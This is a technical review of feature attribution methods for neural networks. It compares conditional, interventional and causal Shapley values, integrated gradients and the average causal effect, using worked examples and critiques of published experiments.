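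A gradient measures the effect of a tiny intervention in a single case. Because the intervention is so small, gradients miss the effect in the one-input network of Sundararajan and colleagues. Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that an input's gradient depends on the values of the other inputs. For the product x₁x₂ at (5, 1000), the gradient is 1,000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, although they regard x₂ as the larger contributor. This judgement needs a baseline, because setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

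The attribution that integrated gradients gives an input depends on the other inputs as well as the baseline. For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of (2, 2), the attribution of x₁ = 3 is 3.5 if x₂ is 5, and 51 if x₂ is 100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because x₁ has the same value both times. However, raising x₁ from 2 to 3 does add more to the product when x₂ is larger, so each number is a reasonable description of its own case. A single number for x₁ in general requires averaging over the values of x₂.

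### Averaging over impossible inputs

Averaging in this way also has a drawback, because it can require evaluating f on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the two inputs are always equal in the data, but computing the marginal expectation for x₁ = 1 requires f(1, 0). This does no harm if f is simply x₁. But if f is a trained network, we don't know in advance what it will output for such an input, and its training doesn't ensure that the output will be sensible.

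Consider three functions that return the same output for every case in the data. Their Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) are:

| Function | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |
| x₂ | 1/4 and 1/4 | 0 and 1/2 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 1/4 and 1/4 | 5.5 and −5 |

The interventional values describe each function correctly, since the third one would return 11 for the input (1, 0). But the three functions agree on the training data, so which one a network learned may be an accident. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) generalises this point. Whenever the inputs satisfy some constraint, such as x₁ = x₂, many functions agree on all real cases and differ elsewhere. These functions all have the same conditional Shapley values.

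Frye and colleagues show why this could matter in an audit for discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of the people, and the two networks had similar conditional Shapley values. But the new network's interventional Shapley value for sex was zero, so an auditor who looked only at that value might conclude that the bias was gone. Kumar and colleagues describe how a model could be made to mislead an auditor deliberately, by discriminating on real cases but behaving fairly on the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates.

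This is the most serious objection to interventional attribution, but the auditor cannot get a clear answer from conditioning either. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, that a conditional value will make a network seem to use sex when it does not. In the table above, the conditional value of x₂ is 1/4 whether the function uses only x₁ or only x₂. A conditional value for sex shows that sex carries information about the predictions, but the network may be using sex itself, a stand-in for it, or something legitimate that happens to correlate with it.

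Frye and colleagues also report an experiment on outliers. Each case had 20 inputs that were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of the cases, the first five inputs read the opposite of the other 15. A standard outlier detector found all of these cases. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the first five inputs received the five largest attributions. The interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while the conditional ones were wrong far less often. The errors arose because interventional explanations combine values from different cases, which creates new outliers. Correctness here depends on how the researchers generated the data, not on how the detector works, so the test favours conditioning much as the linear experiments favour intervention.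 Still, anyone who asks why a case is unusual would want to know about the first five inputs.

Conditioning also has practical problems. A model with d inputs has 2ᵈ sets S to condition on, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. The data rarely contain enough matching cases. If every value of every input occurs only once, the only match is the case itself, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that all inputs then receive equal attributions. Researchers therefore estimate the conditional distributions with an additional model, so the explanation partly depends on that model.

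Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditional Shapley value also depends on which inputs one includes. If x₁ is the only one, its value in the example is 1/2. Adding the copy x₂ reduces it to 1/4, and a second copy would reduce it to 1/6, although the function has not changed. The interventional value of x₁ remains 1/2. They regard the choice between the conditional and interventional versions as a dilemma.

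### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional and conditional values are right for different purposes. Interventional values are true to the model because they assign credit only to inputs the model uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they divide credit among inputs that carry the same information.

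Their example of the first purpose is a bank's model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This result was guaranteed because the model's log odds are linear in the inputs, so setting an input to its average lowers them by exactly its interventional Shapley value. The comparison still illustrates what that value means, and an applicant who asks why they were refused a loan wants the model's behavior explained.

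For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional Shapley value, because conditioning also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped.

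However, another kind of regression, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, worked about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A biologist may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution. Conditioning also doesn't separate the genes that cause the response from those that merely correlate with them, so a biologist can use it to choose which genes to test but would still need to test them.

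Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much each answer added to accuracy on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional Shapley values. So for an accurate model, a conditional value indicates how well an input predicts the outcome, and it would be much the same for any other accurate model.

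This supports the division Chen and colleagues propose. It also favours the interventional version for explaining a network's predictions, because a number that is the same for all accurate networks cannot describe how one of them works. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend being true to the model in most applications of explainable AI. Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should describe a network's behaviour on impossible inputs. That behaviour matters if someone may enter false data or if the correlations may change after training, and much less if neither can happen.

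Current software mostly follows the interventional approach. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use the marginal expectation by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The paper also finds that existing packages for conditional values do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), human analysts rated the version that draws each missing input separately as the clearest, even though it produces the most unrealistic inputs.

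Sarpong and Commey advise authors to state which version they used. Some papers report both, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for a model that predicts income. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value to show separately how a model uses an input and how that input depends on others. Other researchers restrict interventions to realistic inputs or use causal Shapley values, which add causal knowledge about the features (*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, 2026).

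*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two inputs are strongly correlated and have equal effects, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, and that switching to conditional values does not prevent this.

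## The average causal effect of an input

An attribution that describes an input in general, and not just in one case, has to average over the values of the other inputs. The average causal effect (ACE) does this by comparing interventional expectations. For a variable with two values, such as whether patients take a drug, it is

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

For the drug in the first section, this is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15.

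Most network inputs can take many values, and often none of them is an obvious zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who presented their method at a machine learning conference in June 2019, therefore compare each value with the average over all values:

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

baselineᵢ = average of E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] over all a from lowᵢ to highᵢ

Every value in the range counts equally unless the user knows that some interventions are more likely than others. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) instead uses the name ACE for a signed measure of how far two output distributions diverge.

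Suppose half of the bank's applicants earn 20,000 dollars and half earn 80,000, and that debts range from 0 to 40,000. The score is still y = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 3 ReLU(x₂ − 2), with income x₁ and debt x₂ in tens of thousands of dollars. Setting everyone's debt to 4 gives the low earners a score of −6 and the high earners a score of 2, so the interventional expectation is −2. This expectation averages 5 over all debts from 0 to 4. The ACE of a debt of 4 is therefore −2 − 5 = −7, while a debt of 2 has an ACE of 1 and a debt of 0 has an ACE of 5. The ACE forms a curve over the possible debts, and is positive where setting everyone's debt to that value gives a higher average score than a random setting would.

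Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer this baseline to a fixed one, such as zero, because it doesn't depend on where an input's scale starts. If someone adds 10 to every input and adjusts the network so that its predictions stay the same, an input of zero now corresponds to an original value of −10. The range moves with the inputs, so the ACE is unchanged. However, the method does not guarantee completeness, since the ACEs of the inputs need not add up to the difference between two predictions.

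Statisticians have drawn essentially the same curve since 2001 under the name "partial dependence plot". *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) defines this plot as the average prediction when one input has a fixed value and the others vary as they do in the data. For the inputs of a network, this average is exactly E[y | do(xᵢ = α)], so an ACE curve is a partial dependence plot moved up or down until its average is zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added the causal justification, a faster way to estimate the curve, and an extension to recurrent networks.

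### Estimating the curve

The direct way to find an interventional expectation is to set xᵢ to α in every training case, run the network on each and average the outputs. With n cases, this takes n runs for each value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this too slow and also expect the estimate to have high variance when there are many inputs. The concern about variance is hard to justify, because the standard error of an average depends on the spread of the outputs and the number of cases. For an output between 0 and 1, a random sample of 10,000 cases gives a standard error of at most 0.005, however many inputs there are.

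Their own method looks at the network around a single point:

1. Compute the mean of every input and the covariance of every pair of inputs in the training data.
2. Choose evenly spaced values of α. For each one, form a list μ of the input means, but with α in place of the mean of xᵢ. Set all covariances that involve xᵢ to zero, because an input that someone has fixed does not vary.
3. Approximate the network around μ and average the approximation over the data.
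4. Fit a polynomial to the results.
5. Average the polynomial over the range of xᵢ to get the baseline, and subtract it.

Step 3 uses a second-order Taylor expansion. If gⱼ is the first derivative of f with respect to input j, and Hⱼₖ is the second derivative with respect to inputs j and k, both at μ, then

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ)

The average of xⱼ − μⱼ is zero, so the first sum disappears. The products in the second sum average out to the covariances Cⱼₖ, which leaves

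E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ Cⱼₖ

The second term can matter a lot. For example, if f = ab² and b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then under do(a = α) the first term is α × 0² = 0. The second derivative with respect to b is 2α, so the second term is ½ × 2α × 1 = α, which is the correct answer.

To use the training data in step 2, Chattopadhyay and colleagues must assume that the inputs do not cause one another, though they may share hidden causes. Intervening on one input therefore does not change the distribution of the others. In their example, someone paints over part of a picture, and the neighbouring pixels don't change even though the same lighting affected all of them. The assumption always holds for the numbers that enter a feedforward network, but often not for the real features those numbers represent.

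This assumption fails in a recurrent network that uses its outputs as later inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculate the means and covariances by running the network again over the training sequences. To limit the computation, they look back only as far as earlier inputs still affect the output.

The polynomial from step 4 is called a causal regressor. Bayesian model selection, which balances fit against complexity, determines its degree. Once the polynomial is fitted, a user can use it to calculate the ACE of any value without running the network again. The regressor also gives a variance, and where this is large, the user should compute the expectation at more values of α. A polynomial cannot reproduce sharp corners, such as the one in the loan curve at a debt of 2.

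For one input and m values of α, the direct average takes about n × m passes through the network. The expansion takes about k × m, where k is the number of inputs, because computing the second derivatives takes about k passes. The saving is large when there are many more training cases than inputs. For networks with many inputs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid computing the second derivatives one by one. They find the directions v₁, v₂, … in which the inputs vary independently, scale each by its standard deviation, and use

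Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ Cⱼₖ ≈ Σᵣ [f(μ + εvᵣ) + f(μ − εvᵣ) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

with a very small ε. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers, this reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

The method can still be slow for sequences. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) timed it on three sets of flight simulator data. The full calculation took between 65 and 176 minutes, and the shortcut took between 20 and 91. They reduced the time to at most 3 minutes by reusing stored means and covariances from similar cases and replacing the second derivatives with products of first derivatives. The replacement is questionable because these products are generally not zero for a linear network, whose second derivatives are all zero.

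### What the estimate loses in ReLU networks

The expansion assumes that the network is smooth, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero within each piece and undefined where pieces meet. The second term of the estimate therefore vanishes, leaving only f(μ), the output for a single average case.

In the loan example, the mean income is 50,000 dollars, although no applicant earns that amount. The estimate gives the following results:

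| Debt set to | Interventional expectation | Estimate f(μ) | ACE | Estimated ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | −7 | −8.5 |

At a debt of 4, the first hidden neuron is inactive for the low earners and active for the high earners. It is active for the imaginary average applicant, so the estimate misses the difference between the two groups. Even the values for debts of 0 and 2 are wrong in the last column, because errors elsewhere on the curve change the baseline from 5 to 4.5.

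Researchers who study interactions between inputs have met the same problem. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that methods based on second derivatives cannot detect any interaction in a ReLU network. It replaces each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth function called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

This approaches the ReLU as β grows. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead averages the network's output over random noise around the input. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interactions in image classifiers, also has to smooth the ReLUs first. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the second derivatives of a ReLU network can still be defined for use inside an integral, but the ACE estimate needs their values at a single point.

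Smoothing restores the second term, but the result then depends on the amount of smoothing. For a ReLU network, averaging over actual cases seems safer because it needs no derivatives and its only approximation comes from the choice of sample.

### A product of two inputs

The product of two inputs from the previous section, now written f = ab, shows what the ACE measures. With a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients gave a = 3 very different attributions at (3, 5) and (3, 100), because the derivative with respect to a is the current value of b. Since a rises by 1, its attribution is the average value of b on the line from the baseline to the input:

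at (3, 5): (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5

at (3, 100): (2 + 100) / 2 = 51

To compute the ACE, we need ranges for both inputs. Let a range evenly from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 100, so that their averages are 2 and 50. Then

E[ab | do(a = α)] = α × 50

baseline = 2 × 50 = 100

ACE(a = 3) = 150 − 100 = 50

This calculation does not use the actual value of b, so the ACE of a = 3 is 50 at both (3, 5) and (3, 100). The ACE of b changes from (5 − 50) × 2 = −90 to (100 − 50) × 2 = 100. This fits the view of Chattopadhyay and colleagues that only b accounts for the difference between the two outputs.

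Integrated gradients measure how much a contributed to the change from f(2, 2) to this particular output, which depends on b. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes them as the average effect of tiny interventions along the line, multiplied by the distance the input moves. The ACE instead measures how setting a to 3 in every case would compare, on average, with setting it to other values. Someone who wants to know why one applicant received a low score needs integrated gradients, while a bank that wants to know how debt generally affects its network's scores needs the ACE.

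The ACEs also leave out part of the individual prediction. At (3, 5) the output is 15, which is 85 below the average of 100, but the two ACEs add up to 50 − 90 = −40. The remaining −45 is the interaction (3 − 2) × (5 − 50), which can't be attributed to either input alone.

Finally, the ACE depends on the input's range. If a can go up to 10 instead of 4, its average is 5, and the ACE of a = 3 becomes (3 − 5) × 50 = −100. The function and the input are the same, but 3 is now below the average. Anyone who reports an ACE should therefore report the input ranges too.

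### When the effects cancel

Now let b range from −50 to 50, so that its average is zero. For every value α,

E[ab | do(a = α)] = α × 0 = 0

The ACE of a is zero everywhere, even though a affects nearly every prediction. Raising a from 1 to 3 raises the output from 50 to 150 when b is 50, but lowers it from −50 to −150 when b is −50. Zero is the correct value of the ACE, so a better estimate would not help. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that for a product, partial dependence recovers each factor up to a constant multiplier. In this example, the multiplier for a is zero.

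Goldstein and colleagues found the same failure in a trained model. They generated 1,000 cases from

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where all three inputs range evenly from −1 to 1, and the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The slope for X₂ is therefore −5 in half of the cases and 5 in the other half. They fitted a model made of many small decision trees, and its average curve for X₂ was nearly flat, although X₂ strongly affects individual predictions.

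They address this by drawing a separate curve for each case. They call these individual conditional expectation plots, although each curve shows what happens when one sets the input rather than observes it. In this example, about half of the curves rise and half fall. The average of all the curves is the partial dependence plot, so drawing both loses no information.

They also applied this to a model of house prices in Boston. On average, the predicted price fell slightly with the age of the houses in an area, but it rose in some areas, mainly where the houses had more rooms than usual. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still recommends individual curves for this reason, but warns that differences between patients' curves may come from noise or overfitting. Such differences are then real features of the model, but a doctor may learn little about the patients from them.

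Cancellation matters most when someone uses an ACE to show that an input has no effect. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, trained networks to follow expert knowledge and used the 2019 algorithm to check the results. One network predicted whether people would commit another crime, and its predictions were not supposed to depend directly on race. Training brought the ACE for African Americans closer to zero, reducing its typical distance from 0.055 to 0.016, while accuracy fell only from 67.9 to 67.1 per cent. But the ACE would also be near zero if race raised the predicted risk for some people and lowered it for others. The training method guards against this better than the ACE does, because it penalises the derivative of the prediction with respect to race for each person separately.

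Another approach measures how much of the output's variance comes from each input. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) shows that when inputs are independent, its measure gives each input its own share of the variance plus an equal part of every interaction it takes part in. In the example with b from −50 to 50, b alone accounts for 75 per cent of the variance and the interaction for 25 per cent, so the measure gives 12.5 per cent to a and 87.5 per cent to b. This correctly shows that a matters, but not which values of a raise the output. The paper's experiments do not compare the measure with the ACE.

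### The 2019 experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the ACE in four experiments, all on small networks. The most informative one used artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. In one class, the first three numbers were close to 1, and in the other they were close to −1. The remaining numbers were noise around zero. A recurrent network with a single hidden neuron learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94 per cent accuracy.

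A network that used all the evidence would use the first three inputs. To find out whether this one did, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each of the three in turn with noise and counted how many of a million predictions changed:

| Input | ACE | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

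They conclude that the network uses only two of the inputs, and that the ACE showed this while integrated gradients did not. The result for the third input favours the ACE, although the maps show only positive attributions, so the zero shown for that input could stand for a negative value. For the other two inputs, the test favours integrated gradients, because the first input changed over 200 times as many predictions as the second but has the smaller ACE.

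The test also replaces only one input at a time. Because the first three inputs carry the same information, the third may affect the network's output only when the first two are unclear. Integrated gradients would detect this effect near an all-zero baseline, where the first two inputs are small. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead attribute the result to correlations between the inputs, but integrated gradients do not use the distribution of the data.

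The second experiment used the Iris data, which contain four measurements of flowers from three species. The causal regressors showed that small petals favour the species setosa, medium ones versicolor and large ones virginica. A decision tree trained on the same data divided the species in much the same way. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove what the network does, because the tree is a separate model. The network also used ReLUs, so the estimate missed any curvature from their corners. Partial dependence plots already offered this kind of global view of a network, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that no other attribution method does.

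The third experiment used the recurrent network trained on NASA flight recordings to predict the course of a flight. Its outputs depended on roughly the last 20 seconds. One flight had landed on a slippery runway, where the pilot could not brake in time. For the predicted sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown, the ACE highlighted acceleration, pitch and roll during the preceding seven seconds. The ACE showed no clear pattern for a normal flight, and the maps from integrated gradients looked similar for both flights. The official report on the landing is consistent with the ACE results, but it describes what happened to the aircraft, not how the network made its predictions, and the comparison covers only two flights.

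The last experiment used a network that generates images of handwritten digits. Ten of its inputs are switches that select the digit, and ten others control how it looks. The ACE of each switch was positive at the pixels where its digit appears. One of the other inputs controlled rotation, another controlled size, and the rest had no visible effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues confirmed this by changing the inputs and looking at the images. Here they calculated the expectations by random sampling, so the experiment supports the definition of the ACE but does not test the Taylor estimate.

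Only two of the four experiments have anything like a ground truth. The digit switches have a known function, and the replacement test shows directly how the sequence network responds to a change. For the flowers and the flights, readers can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. The paper compares its method only with integrated gradients, and only on the sequences and the flights. Occlusion would have been an obvious addition, since the replacement test is a form of it.

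### Later tests and criticism

In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) object that the 2019 method requires access to a network's structure and weights, which users often lack. The Taylor estimate does require this access, but the direct average only requires running the network. Khademi and Honavar instead treat the network's inputs and outputs as observational data and apply six statistical methods for estimating effects from such data.

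On artificial data with the same kind of rule, but with 12 inputs and a feedforward network, all six methods found clear effects for the first three inputs. Khademi and Honavar report no effect for the other nine, although four of the methods gave the last input a p-value of 0.04, below the paper's threshold of 0.05. On a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease, the methods gave very different estimates, ranging from about −4,800 to 23,800 for one voice measurement. Anyone who can run the network can avoid this uncertainty by setting the input and averaging the outputs.

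Reddy and colleagues, who include one of the authors of the 2019 method, compared several attributions with known or estimated causal effects in four datasets. The average errors were:

| Data | Integrated gradients | ACE | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Proteins | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

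The ACE had smaller errors than integrated gradients on every dataset except lung cancer, but causal Shapley values had the smallest errors of the three methods on the lung cancer and protein data. These errors are measured against effects in the world, including those that pass through other inputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show only direct effects, and the same is true of the ACE for a feedforward network. The ACE can therefore describe a network exactly and still have a large error in this comparison.

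## Inputs that cause one another, and causes in the world

More people hire bicycles in summer than in winter, largely because summer is warmer. Suppose a network predicts how many bikes people will hire in a city each day. The input x₁ describes the season, from −1 in midwinter to 1 in midsummer, and x₂ is the temperature in degrees above the yearly average. After training, the network gives the season a weight of zero and computes

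y = 100x₂

where y is the number of bikes above the average. The real temperature x̃₂ depends on the real season x̃₁:

x̃₂ = 10x̃₁ + u

Here u is the day's weather, which averages zero. The inputs record the real features, so x₁ = x̃₁ and x₂ = x̃₂.

Together these equations form a joint SCM of the world and the network, in which the season affects the prediction only through the temperature. The season's direct effect on the prediction is zero, so changing only the season field from −1 to 1 leaves the prediction the same. Its total effect is 2,000 bikes, because a midsummer day is on average 20 degrees warmer than a midwinter day and the network predicts more bikes when it is warmer.

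### Direct, indirect and total effects

Reddy and colleagues define these effects by comparing a new value a of a feature with a reference value a*. Let z(a) be the values that the features it affects take when someone sets it to a, and let y(a, z) be the resulting prediction. Then

total effect = E[y(a, z(a))] − E[y(a*, z(a*))]

direct effect = E[y(a, z(a*))] − E[y(a*, z(a*))]

indirect effect = E[y(a*, z(a))] − E[y(a*, z(a*))]

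For the loan applicant who sells a flat to repay 10,000 dollars, the direct effect on the score is 5 points, the indirect effect through the lost rent is −2, and the total effect is 3.

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this fails when features interact. Suppose y = x₁x₂ and x₂ always equals x₁. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0 because each changes only one factor and leaves the other at 0. The effects add up to the total if we measure the indirect effect after changing x₁, which here gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1.

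### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, split the indirect effect off in this second way. They keep the Shapley formula, but a group S of features now earns the average prediction after someone sets the real features in S:

v(S) = E[y | do(x̃_S = x_S)]

Features that depend on those in S respond to the change. Setting only the network's inputs would leave those dependent features unchanged and give the marginal expectation again.

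Take a winter day with x₁ = −0.8 and a temperature 2 degrees below the yearly average. The network predicts 200 bikes fewer than average. Setting only the season gives an expected temperature of −8 and a prediction of −800. Setting only the temperature gives −200, and so does setting both. The causal Shapley values are therefore

season: ½ (−800 − 0) + ½ (−200 + 200) = −400

temperature: ½ (−200 − 0) + ½ (−200 + 800) = 200

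The season's share is entirely indirect, and the temperature's is entirely direct. The temperature gets a positive value because the day is mild for winter, although it is colder than the yearly average.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* take a different approach. Instead of averaging over all orders in which features can join the group, they use only orders in which causes come before their effects. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which introduced them, combined this restriction with conditional expectations, but in this chain interventional ones give the same result. The table compares the winter day with an autumn day that has the same temperature and x₁ = 0.2:

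| Shapley values for season and temperature | Autumn day | Winter day |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and −200 | 0 and −200 |
| Causal, all orders | 100 and −300 | −400 and 200 |
| Causal, asymmetric | 200 and −400 | −800 and 600 |

Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on bike hire in Washington, D.C., using a model made of decision trees. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 bikes. The marginal values were almost the same for the two days and attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and the symmetric causal values gave weight to both temperature and season. They prefer the causal explanations because people usually compare an event with what is normal in its context, and 13 degrees is warm for December.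 This is plausible, but they did not test the explanations on users.

They see a use for asymmetric values when events follow a clear order in time, since people tend to blame the root cause. However, these values can change abruptly with the assumed graph. Consider a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, with all four combinations equally common. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength from x₁ to x₂, the asymmetric values jump to 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, because x₁ must come first and knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the output. The symmetric values stay at 1/4.

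*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* criticizes both versions. In the symmetric version, the temperature is added before the season in half of the orders, so it receives credit for warmth that the season caused. In the asymmetric version, a cause is always added before its effects, so it gets no credit for what it would contribute after them. The paper proposes setting the value that passes along one arrow at a time, then adding up the credit for the arrows that leave each feature.

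Its main example has x̃₂ = x̃₁ + u, where x̃₁ and u are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two features. At x̃₁ = 1 and x̃₂ = 2, the paper reports symmetric causal values of 3/4 and 5/4, and values of 3/2 and 1/2 for its own method. These figures are inconsistent because they start from an output of zero but average over u elsewhere. Starting from the average output, which is 1, gives symmetric values of 1/4 and 3/4, and 1/2 each for the paper's method. The equal split is reasonable because x̃₁ and u are both 1/2 above their averages. But asymmetric causal values give the same split, so the example shows no advantage over them.

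*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts integrated gradients to a causal graph by changing the path from the baseline to the input. On the winter day, the temperature moves from 0 to −2, with the season contributing −8 degrees and the weather 6. With a slope of 100, the season therefore gets −800 and the temperature 600, as in the asymmetric version. The method's advantage is speed. Michiels and colleagues applied it to networks with up to 6,941 genes as inputs, while Heskes and colleagues used seven features.

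One of these networks predicted whether blood cells had been exposed to interferon. The causal method ranked the regulators that drive the response higher than ordinary integrated gradients did, while integrated gradients gave higher ranks to the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells. A biologist looking for drivers of the response would prefer the causal method's ranking, but that does not show that it better describes which inputs the network uses.

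### Building the links into the network

Reddy and colleagues put the arrows between features into the network itself. They add connections among its inputs according to a causal graph that the user supplies, and train it in two alternating phases:

1. Train the ordinary layers on the recorded inputs, with the new connections frozen.
2. Compute each caused input from its causes through the new connections, and train the whole network on the result. A penalty keeps the computed values close to the recorded ones.

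In such a network, changing the season also changes the temperature, so one can calculate indirect effects from the network's own equations. But this method requires training a new network and cannot explain one already in use.

In one experiment with artificial data, a feature W influenced the target only through two other features. Adding its links halved the typical error in its total effect, from 0.08 to 0.04. A feature with no links to other inputs had an error of 0.10 either way. The average errors on three other datasets were:

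| Data | New method | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Lung cancer | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Proteins | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The lung cancer result is effectively a tie, because the new method's error there varied by 0.33 between runs. For the car data, nobody knows the true graph, so Reddy and colleagues drew one from domain knowledge and checked each arrow with the language model GPT-3.5. They had no independent measure of the true effects, so a low error mostly shows that the network matches their assumptions.

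The comparison also puts causal Shapley values at a disadvantage. On the winter day, the season's total effect relative to the average is −800, but its symmetric causal Shapley value is only −400, because the formula credits part of that effect to the temperature. Causal Shapley values should therefore not be expected to reproduce total effects, which may partly explain why they had the largest errors on the artificial data.

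### What a feature adds by itself

The intrinsic causal contribution of the temperature distinguishes between warmth that comes from the season and warmth that comes from the day's weather, which the total effect does not. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for causal graphs in general, and Saha and colleagues applied it to neural networks. They explain it with a relay race in which runner B receives the baton late from A and hands it over even later to C. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B added.

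To calculate it, one writes every feature in terms of independent noise terms, one for each feature. The contribution of feature j is the share of the output's variance that its noise term uⱼ explains beyond a set I of other noise terms:

[Var(E[y | u_I, uⱼ]) − Var(E[y | u_I])] / Var(y)

In the bike example, the season has no cause in the model and is its own noise term, so

y = 1,000x̃₁ + 100u

If the season has a variance of 0.5 and the weather a variance of 25, they contribute 500,000 and 250,000 to the variance of y. The season's intrinsic contribution is therefore two thirds of the variance, and the temperature's is one third. A measure based only on the network's inputs would attribute all of the variance to the temperature.

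These shares do not depend on I because the example is linear, but in general they do. Saha and colleagues average either over all orders of the features or only over orders that put causes first. Averaging over causes-first orders needs only ordinary data and the graph, while averaging over all orders also requires a model of how the noise terms produce the features. They use a generative model for this and assume there are no hidden common causes.

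Their experiments leave some doubt about the method. They kept the inputs that each explanation ranked highest, set the others to zero and measured how much the output changed. The change was about 7 per cent smaller than with the next-best method on the car data and about 6 per cent smaller on data about criminal reoffending. But they set inputs without regard to the links between features, so the test does not cover what is new about the measure.

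On artificial data, the measure gave almost no credit to a feature that affects the target only through two others. Saha and colleagues say this result is expected, but it doesn't follow from their definition, which credits a feature's noise term for everything it contributes, including through other features. That is why the season gets two thirds of the credit in the bike example.

### Whether an explanation should include these links

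In their paper on feature relevance, Janzing and colleagues leave out the links between real features, because one can change an input without changing the world. Heskes and colleagues reject this separation of inputs from real features. They object that marginal values ignore root causes, such as genetic markers, that work through other features, and that people do not normally assign causes this way.

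The two sides answer different questions. An engineer who asks what happens if the thermometer reads two degrees too high needs the direct effect of the temperature input, which raises the prediction by 200 in any season. An auditor who asks whether a bank's network uses an applicant's sex also needs direct effects. A bike company that asks why its network predicts so little demand in winter needs the total effect of the season.

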